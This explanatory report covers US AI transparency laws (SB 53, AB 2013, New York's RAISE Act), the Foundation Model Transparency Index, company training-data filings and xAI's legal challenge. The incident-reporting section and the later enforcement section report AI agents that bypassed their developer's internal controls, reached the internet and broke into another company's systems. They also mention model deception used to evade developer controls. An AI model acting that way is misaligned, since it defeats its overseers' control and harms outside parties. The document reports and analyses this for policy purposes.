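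Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the definition of "deploy", which CounselStack reproduces, covers only making a model available to a third party and excludes access mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally without publishing a report on it. Large developers instead send regular, non-public summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

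Other parts of the law deal with honesty and secrecy:

- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework either. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.
- Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.
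- Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives missing frameworks, disclosures and incident reports as examples of violations. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue as well.

Whistleblower protection matters because SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could say that it hardly uses them. Employees may then be the only people who can tell the state that what happened inside the company differs from its published account.

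### Reporting incidents

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and it covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Deception by a model counts even if no one is injured, but only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

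An incident in July 2026 shows why the wording matters. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A break-in like that could do serious damage without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars in losses. The duty to report it would then depend on whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deception and how much evidence it gave of catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to assess.

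Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty under American law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Federal rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear obligation to tell the public.

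### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and lets them redact trade secrets. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The terms Hochul announced are stricter in a few respects. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office could build expertise that a prosecutor who takes an occasional case would lack, although much will depend on its staff and what they can inspect.

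### What the force of law adds

A company that broke its 2023 pledges risked only embarrassment. SB 53 allows the state to punish a large developer for violating its own framework or lying about following it. The law also makes it riskier to revise a framework without explanation. If xAI's removal of its two numerical limits was a material change, the company owed the public a justification, and the June framework doesn't contain one.

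However, the law hardly limits what a company may write in its framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches thresholds, but does not require a measurable threshold. A vague framework is therefore legally safer than a precise one, since it is much easier to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that its safeguards weren't "appropriate".

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by keeping two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Both companies make their more ambitious promises outside the document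 they are legally required to follow. The law still partly covers those promises, because its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document contains them, but a company that openly changes a voluntary promise has not misled anyone by doing so.

One good reason for having two documents is that a company that risks a fine for every ambitious goal it misses will publish fewer ambitious goals. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher quotes, considers it a strength that the law doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best ones. Gallagher argues that the companies shouldn't choose them either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and auditors check companies against those rules.

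The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR's comparison quotes this requirement beside SB 53, which has no equivalent. Regulators may see more detail than the public, since OpenAI's published framework is only a summary of the one it keeps for the EU.

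The fines are also small. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company found to have lied about safety could lose customers, but the fine alone would hardly change a decision about releasing a major model.

### Enforcement in 2026

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group outside the government, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It argued that OpenAI may have broken the law when it released Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. As with the 2023 promise to publish reports, outsiders needed no access to the company to check whether a document was missing.

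California was already investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records, a power that readers of its safety framework don't have.

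In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also objects to the company's "deceptive safety claims". Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on what a company wrote in its framework. These are allegations, and in early December the case was only about three weeks old.

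OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the company disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This was the kind of halt the frameworks describe, but OpenAI disclosed it in an account of what it had changed since its agents broke into another company's systems.

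## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company decides what goes into its own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by using the same 100 questions for every company. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

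Wan and colleagues also published the latest edition in a journal in 2026, but no newer edition had appeared by early December of that year. The current scores therefore describe models that companies offered in about May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

### How the researchers score a company

The researchers call their questions indicators and sort them into upstream, model and downstream groups. Each indicator has an invented example of a good answer and notes on what earns the point. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for describing how it organises its staff as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

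Wan and colleagues describe the process for 2025:

1. The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions within four weeks, or six if it needed longer. Seven agreed.
2. The team chose six important companies that had not agreed, including Anthropic and xAI, and wrote their reports from public documents.
3. Two team members scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, compared with 75.6% in the study of the White House commitments, probably because the index's notes spell out what counts.
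4. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Many then exchanged long e-mails with the team or met with it online.

In that last step, the discussions, companies each corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators. This raised the average score by almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university centre that hosts the index, publishes all 13 reports, so readers can check the results.

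The team wrote six of the reports itself and also used an AI agent to search for information for them. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its work. Even specialists therefore overlook a good part of what companies publish, especially facts about use, which are scattered over many web pages.

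### One question, two answers

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. The notes list the possible methods: using public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create it, generating it with other models, or something else.

IBM names four methods of acquiring data in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, and it earned the point: public datasets, crawling, licensing and generating data with models. OpenAI's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, comes from the o3 system card. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", along with information from partners and material that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". OpenAI got no point because the scorers found the exact methods unclear.

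IBM's answer gives a complete list, so evidence that IBM had trained the model on its customers' prompts would prove the answer wrong. OpenAI's answer may cover more kinds of data, but its list begins with "including", so no omitted source could contradict it. OpenAI also groups its users with its trainers and researchers, so someone who uses ChatGPT can't tell from the answer how much her conversations contributed.

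OpenAI did earn the point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how websites can block it. Anyone who runs a website can check whether GPTBot follows the site's blocking instructions, as they can with Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

Specific answers can also serve as checks on one another. IBM says that its model Granite 3.0 8B has 8 billion parameters, that it trained the model on 12 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and that this took 5.66 × 10^23 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

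6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^23

That is within about 2% of IBM's figure. This check would expose a careless error, but it doesn't prove the numbers are true, since a company could invent three consistent ones.

IBM's total of 95 counts acceptable answers, and some of them contain little information. When asked how it pays for licensed data, IBM wrote that three suppliers get "a license fee" and that its contract with a fourth forbids disclosure. The scoring rules allow a point for that. IBM also earned the points for three questions about new data made by people by saying it had acquired none. Its figure for computation is for Granite 3.0, although its entry in the index is the newer Granite 3.3.

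### The scores

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Flagship's weights open in 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | No | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | No | Company |
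| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Yes | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Yes | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | No | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | No | Index team |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | | |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The team had gathered public information itself in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, in which they disclosed previously unpublished facts on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

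### How much of the fall is real

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but only part of that can mean that companies disclosed less.

Much of the fall comes from scoring different companies. The four newcomers averaged under 22 points, while several companies from 2024 dropped out. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49.

The team also changed the questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Several became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a broad description of what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Others became easier, because the team now asks for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Unless the 2024 answers are rescored under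 the new questions, nobody can say how much of the six-point fall comes from the changes to the questions.

According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. This affects the scores because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report, while the Index team can only use what it finds. Reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points, and those the team wrote averaged 25.

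Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released code or a change log. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these and the others averaged 3.5, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in openness.

Mistral's fall of 37 points is hard to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from open-weight to closed. Meta's score fell 29 points, which a change of author can't explain because Meta wrote its own report both times.

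The clearest evidence of reduced disclosure comes from cases where a company had published a particular fact about an earlier model and left it out for a newer one:

- **AI21 Labs** gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens), as well as the computation, energy and carbon emissions of training. It gave none of these in 2025.
- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure in 2024 as the provider of its computing power. In 2025 it named nobody.
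- **Meta** said in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it named the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.

OpenAI did not disclose whose computers it uses, though nine of the 13 companies disclosed whose they use. OpenAI surely knows the answer, so neither ignorance nor the difficulty of the question explains the omission.

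### Why open weights are not enough

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the others. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

Publishing weights mainly reveals basic facts about the model, such as its size and structure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned 75% of the points for basic model information, while Google, Amazon and OpenAI earned none. But the weights don't reveal which documents the company used, whom it paid, how much energy it consumed or what dangers it tested for. Alibaba got no points on risks, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek got any on monitoring after release.

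An open-weight developer can't see what people do with a model after they download it, so it doesn't know the answers to some questions about use. Under the scoring rules, a company can still earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

Newer models show the same pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full openness is possible, at least for a publicly backed developer.

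### Is the information too complicated to give?

Complexity is a weak excuse for disclosing little, given how widely the scores vary. IBM earned all 34 points for upstream information, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was also the only company that both described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and gave outsiders access to it.

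The index's questions are modest, even for companies with much larger models than IBM's. Most questions about data sources require only the top five, and the question about data size requires only one significant figure, so a company with a huge dataset can answer that it trained on about 40 trillion tokens. IBM may still have had an easier job. Training Granite 3.0 8B took less than a hundredth of the computation that brings a developer under California's SB 53, and a company with a much larger model may have more data, suppliers and lawsuits to worry about.

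The companies seldom say that a question is too hard to answer. Anthropic said of 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said more specifically that figures for computation could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them. Google cited difficulties of measurement for only a few subjects, such as environmental impact and the effects of its models after release.

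These are reasons for not wanting to disclose, and some are good. Companies' legal and commercial incentives also discourage disclosure. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to name data sources. Only IBM named its suppliers of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

Business customers, by contrast, give companies a reason to be transparent. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, describes the sales pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made". But one company refused to take part in the index because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

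Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little to gain from reaching the top.

However, unwillingness to disclose doesn't explain every gap. No company, even IBM, earned the point for disclosing train-test overlap, which is a difficult problem.

### Truth and usefulness

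The scorers check whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is true. IBM would keep its point even if its crawler ignored websites that try to block it. IBM named an outside audit firm, Schellman, which had access to IBM's training data while certifying how the company manages AI. But that certificate doesn't confirm the individual answers in the index.

The index can still help with verification, because nobody can check a statement a company hasn't made. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so for the first time because of the index. The study of the White House commitments had found no public information about this from 11 of 16 companies, though it covered a different group and used different criteria.

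A true answer may also be useless to the people who need it. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 users, builders and policymakers from October 2025 to April 2026, asking what information they wanted about AI tools and whether they could get it. The questions covered 13 features. Six were things a user might see in a product, such as source citations or a confidence indicator. The other seven concerned the company and its oversight, including independent audits and information about training data.

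Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they used had it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and set them beside the percentage who answered "yes", leaving out people who didn't know:

| Group | Average importance (0–100) | Said the feature was available | Said current practices meet their needs "very well" |
|---|---|---|---|
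| Users | 82 | 47% | 28% |
| People who build AI or products on it | 84 | 65% | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60% | 49% |

Smith and colleagues calculate a "gap" by subtracting availability from importance, but the size of a gap has no exact meaning because one is a percentage of people and the other is a rating. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. All three want about the same amount of information, but users are much less likely than the other two groups to think they can get it. Some of the information users consider unavailable may exist on a page they have never seen. The figures for audits and training data are also less certain because they exclude "don't know" answers, which many respondents gave on those topics.

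The widest gap for users, at 55 points, was for signs of how confident the system is in an answer. None of the index's 100 indicators covers these signs or whether a chatbot cites its sources, so a company could get a perfect score without helping users judge an answer. The index does cover privacy, the survey users' other main concern. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Google, Meta and several other companies don't explain whether the company will remove a user's data from its training data on request.

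The information people want also depends on what they are doing. Smith and colleagues gave respondents short scenarios and asked them to pick the three most useful features. When little was at stake, 12% of users picked information about what the system should and shouldn't be used for, but 44% did when the question was about health. When builders were choosing between AI models for a product, the share who picked at least one feature about the company or its oversight rose from 56% to 77%. Much of the information in the index is about the company or its oversight, so it probably helps a business choosing a supplier more than it helps someone asking about a symptom.

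Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone. One response is to design each disclosure for a particular audience, as Allison-Hope and Wallace propose. Someone asking about a symptom might see a warning next to the answer, a business customer would get test results and a list of data sources, and a regulator would get a fuller, confidential version.

The drawback is that the company would decide what each group needs to know, and it could move awkward facts into the confidential version. *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examines how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes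 possible.

Companies could avoid most of this problem by publishing one common set of answers, like those in the index, and adding versions for particular readers. But that would take more work than a single report, and in 2025 one company declined the index team's request for a report because its staff were too busy.

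## California's training data law and the summaries companies filed

California law requires companies to disclose where their training data comes from, whereas the index's researchers can only ask. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system that they released in 2022 or later and offer to Californians, free or paid. Unlike SB 53, it applies to small developers as well as large ones. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

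### How legislators softened the bill

As it stood in April 2024, Assembly Member Irwin's bill would have required "a description of each dataset" used to develop a system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a "high-level summary" of the datasets instead. Its staff analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), gives the reason that competitors could combine facts that might be harmless individually and infer exactly what a company had trained on.

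Legislators later loosened other parts of the bill. The table compares the April bill with the enacted text in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Subject | Bill in April 2024 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The source or owner of each dataset | "The sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Size | The number of data points in each dataset | The number for the datasets, "which may be in general ranges" |
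| Content | A clear definition of each category of data, with its format and sample values | The types of labels, or the data's "general characteristics" |
| Cleaning | A description of any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Whether there was any, and its purpose |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only |

The law's twelve categories also include what the data is for, when developers collected it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. Developers must also say whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers that can't be linked to individuals), or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

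The change from "each dataset" to "the datasets" probably deprived the public of more information than any other change. Under the April text, a company with a dataset of novels would have had to say that the dataset was copyrighted and whether it had paid for it. Under the enacted text, the company can pool the novels with everything else and say that its data includes both copyrighted and public domain material, which is true of almost any large collection of web pages.

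The Senate Judiciary Committee conceded in *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) that companies might have no record of when they used a particular dataset. It also cited a 2023 finding by Schaul and colleagues that many companies don't document what their training data contains, even internally, for fear of finding, for example, personal details, copyrighted works or material taken without consent. These companies choose not to know, and a law can address that by requiring them to look. The June 2024 version of the bill let developers of older systems rely on information "reasonably available" to them, but the enacted law doesn't contain that allowance.

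### What four companies filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems. By contrast, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the EU, covers one named model. Google's statement is similarly brief and covers everything from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which quotes parts of it. The law firm Goodwin compared Anthropic's statement, the longest of the three, with OpenAI's in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identifies a specific dataset.

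| Category | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | General descriptions for all its generative AI services together | Public web pages that its crawler collects, data from third parties, material from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data |
| Copyrighted material | "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain" | Datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which Google uses under licences "or pursuant to law" | Data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |
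| Personal information | Some data "may include" it, although OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount | Some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information" | It is "incidentally" present in data from the internet |

xAI's filing also names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

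The law asks whether the data includes copyrighted material, and saying that it "may" doesn't answer the question. Copyright covers a text from the moment someone writes it, so a developer that has copied much of the web can be certain that it has copyrighted material, even if it can't establish the status of each page. Personal information is just as unavoidable. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a separate page, states that some of its material "will incidentally contain personal information". Google's filing comes closest to a plain answer by saying that some datasets "include" such data, but its "and/or" leaves unclear which of two kinds it means.

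OpenAI does give some specifics. It says that it began collecting data in about 2018, that it first used its datasets in 2021 and that they contain trillions of tokens. (The 2021 date presumably excludes systems too old for the law to cover, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.) But Goodwin notes that OpenAI doesn't explain in the filing how it collects public data. Secrecy can't be the reason for the omission, because OpenAI names its crawler elsewhere.

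Anthropic's filing is "on many metrics" the most detailed, writes Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, and it still has large holes:

- **Size.** Anthropic writes of "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, so the true figure is probably thousands of times higher than a reader would guess.
- **Dates.** For the period in which it collected public data, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, its newest public model when Johnston wrote, didn't give one.
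- **Consumer information.** The data may include this "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets, which would be true of any data whatsoever.
- **Books.** Anthropic had a project to scan printed books, destroying them in the process, and it had downloaded pirated ones. It mentions neither in the filing.

Litigation revealed the pirated books, which Anthropic's filing had not mentioned. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary need not mention them, as Johnston acknowledges. But an author who relied on the summary would not have learned about the pirated books, which mattered most to her.

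Johnston's main accusation is that Claude wrote the filing. The detector Pangram classed the text as entirely AI-generated, and because Pangram claims to wrongly flag only one human text in 10,000, Johnston puts the probability that the filing is AI-written at about 99.99%. That doesn't follow, because the probability also depends on how common AI-written filings are, though it is probably still high. The title of the published file also contains the word "DRAFT". The missing dates are a better reason to doubt that Anthropic took the task seriously, whether or not Claude wrote the text.

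### What people would need to be told

Vague filings are only part of the trouble, because even a precise answer to all twelve questions wouldn't tell most people what they want to know. Shen and colleagues call this the "specification gap", the distance between what a law requires and what its goals need. They sort disclosures into levels, from descriptions of the data to the data itself:

| Level | What the outsider gets | What it could be used for |
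|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of the size, sources, cleaning and general contents | Choosing a product whose developer says it used no personal data |
| Supply chain information | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | Finding out whether a company licensed its data or paid workers fairly |
| Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Finding out whether a company used a particular novel |
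| Subset access | Part of the data, such as a random sample | Judging whether the data represents a population well |
| Full access | All the data | All of these purposes |

AB 2013 requires only the kinds of information in the top two rows of the table. A novelist who reads that OpenAI's data "may be protected by copyright" cannot tell whether it includes her book. To find out, she needs membership access (the ability to check whether a specific work is in the training data), which neither California nor the EU requires companies to provide.

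Even with membership access, she would get a specific statement that she couldn't verify, because she would still have to trust the company's search. The result also depends on what counts as a match. An inspector who searches for exact strings of words will miss translations and paraphrases, and a matching famous sentence may have come from a review instead of the book. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit a narrow definition to use a text and still truthfully report no match. Checking from the outside, by studying the model's behaviour, is even harder.

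For some goals, information about training data isn't enough, however detailed it is. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an author who proves that a company used her book still has no claim. A dataset that represents everyone equally can still produce a biased model, and a developer can correct for an unbalanced dataset by giving some examples more weight. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose such choices about the training algorithm.

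### Food labels and a $2,500 penalty

Shen and colleagues looked at how well food labelling works in the United States. Their findings make the nutrition label, which supporters of AI transparency often use as a comparison, a less encouraging example than those supporters suppose.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. In 1994 it tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for the labels, later gave up on checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, though competitors can. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful go ahead with its suit over a Coca-Cola pomegranate drink.

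Food labels are also easier to check than training data summaries. Anyone can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can measure how much of a chatbot's training data was copyrighted just by using it. California has few officials with the expertise to try. Rival companies have the expertise, but a developer whose own summary is just as vague has little reason to sue over someone else's.

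AB 2013 contains no penalty and doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it, which Shen and colleagues call the "enforcement gap". The attorney general would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted every day without a proper summary as a separate violation, the penalties could reach about $900,000 a year. By comparison, Johnston puts Anthropic's settlement of copyright claims over its training data at $1.5 billion, 600,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

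A company that names the books it copied therefore gives evidence to people who may sue it for enormous sums, while one that writes "may be protected by copyright" risks a small penalty. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally choose not to comply. Authors can't easily force companies to disclose either. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, an author must have lost money because the company failed to disclose, not because it used her book. She could obtain restitution or a court order, but no penalty. The state may become more active, though, since its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI.

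The "impact gap" is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. Consumers can punish a bad practice only if someone offers an alternative, and most developers train on as much of the web as they can get. Disclosure rules can also encourage companies to declare too much. After the United States made sesame an allergen that labels must declare, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, an AI company can say its training data "may include" certain material, which protects the company if the material turns up but tells the reader almost nothing.

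Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for the summaries. They also recommend writing them for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy raised the question of format when AB 2013 was still in committee, warning that legislators needed to decide whether they were writing for engineers or for the public. The law says only that the documentation must be on the developer's website.

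### The case for secrecy

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted its summary, which it described as revealing no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more than that, and that the law was unconstitutional for three reasons:

- **Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property.
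- **Speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak, and xAI says California is forcing it to talk about how it builds Grok.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so a company can't know when it has disclosed enough.

Companies have a serious commercial argument for secrecy. They spend heavily on experiments to find out which data to use and how to clean and combine it, and Goodwin calls the result a "secret recipe". Publication destroys a trade secret, and winning in court afterwards can't restore it. Even a partial disclosure may help a competitor. If a company disclosed that it had licensed an archive of engineering drawings a few months before its model became much better at design, its rivals would know what to buy. xAI makes this point about partial accounts of its sources, and the Assembly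 committee softened the bill for the same reason.

AB 2013 also covers systems released since January 2022, two years before Irwin introduced the bill. A company can normally avoid a disclosure rule by staying out of the market, but it can't do that for systems it has already released. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) is sceptical of most of xAI's case but accepts that this weakens California's position.

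The public benefit of listing data sources is less obvious than that of listing food ingredients. A rival's engineers can do far more with the list than someone choosing a chatbot can. Hattingh thinks that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public's interest. Another option is to let companies redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so a company that wants to protect one has to be vague. A vague phrase like "a diverse set of data" is worse for readers than a redaction because it doesn't show that something is missing.

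Companies also keep their summaries vague because they fear lawsuits. A company may sincerely believe that its training is lawful and still expect years of litigation if it lists its sources. Listing them would then put it at a disadvantage to competitors that stay vague.

xAI's case is weakest in connecting these harms to what AB 2013 requires. Hattingh gives the example of a company with a new way of filtering data, which can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries "without apparent difficulty", and xAI believes it has done so too.

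Hattingh also doubts xAI's boldest claim, that the law amounts to an outright seizure of its property, and knows of nobody who has won that argument over a trade secret. xAI's more conventional claim is that the law interferes too much with the property's value. A court would judge that claim by weighing the economic damage, the public purpose and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. xAI says it had no warning. Hattingh replies that California already requires disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides, and that a company entering a new industry should expect rules to follow.

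### The March ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI had established its right to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it, but the company hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had described the AI industry in general and said very little about itself. It hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

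Bernal found the speech claim harder. American courts usually apply their strictest test when a law dictates what someone must say to the public, and few laws pass it. They are more lenient about commercial speech, and most lenient about requirements to state uncontroversial facts about a product. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and applied a test of intermediate strictness, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

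xAI had argued that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its datasets, which Bernal found hard to believe. But he thought there was too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", he wrote, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. A preliminary injunction requires a likelihood.

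Bernal answered xAI's vagueness argument by pointing out that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble. The term "data point" supports xAI's argument better, because the law doesn't specify whether a novel counts as one data point or as more than 100,000 tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to count tokens.

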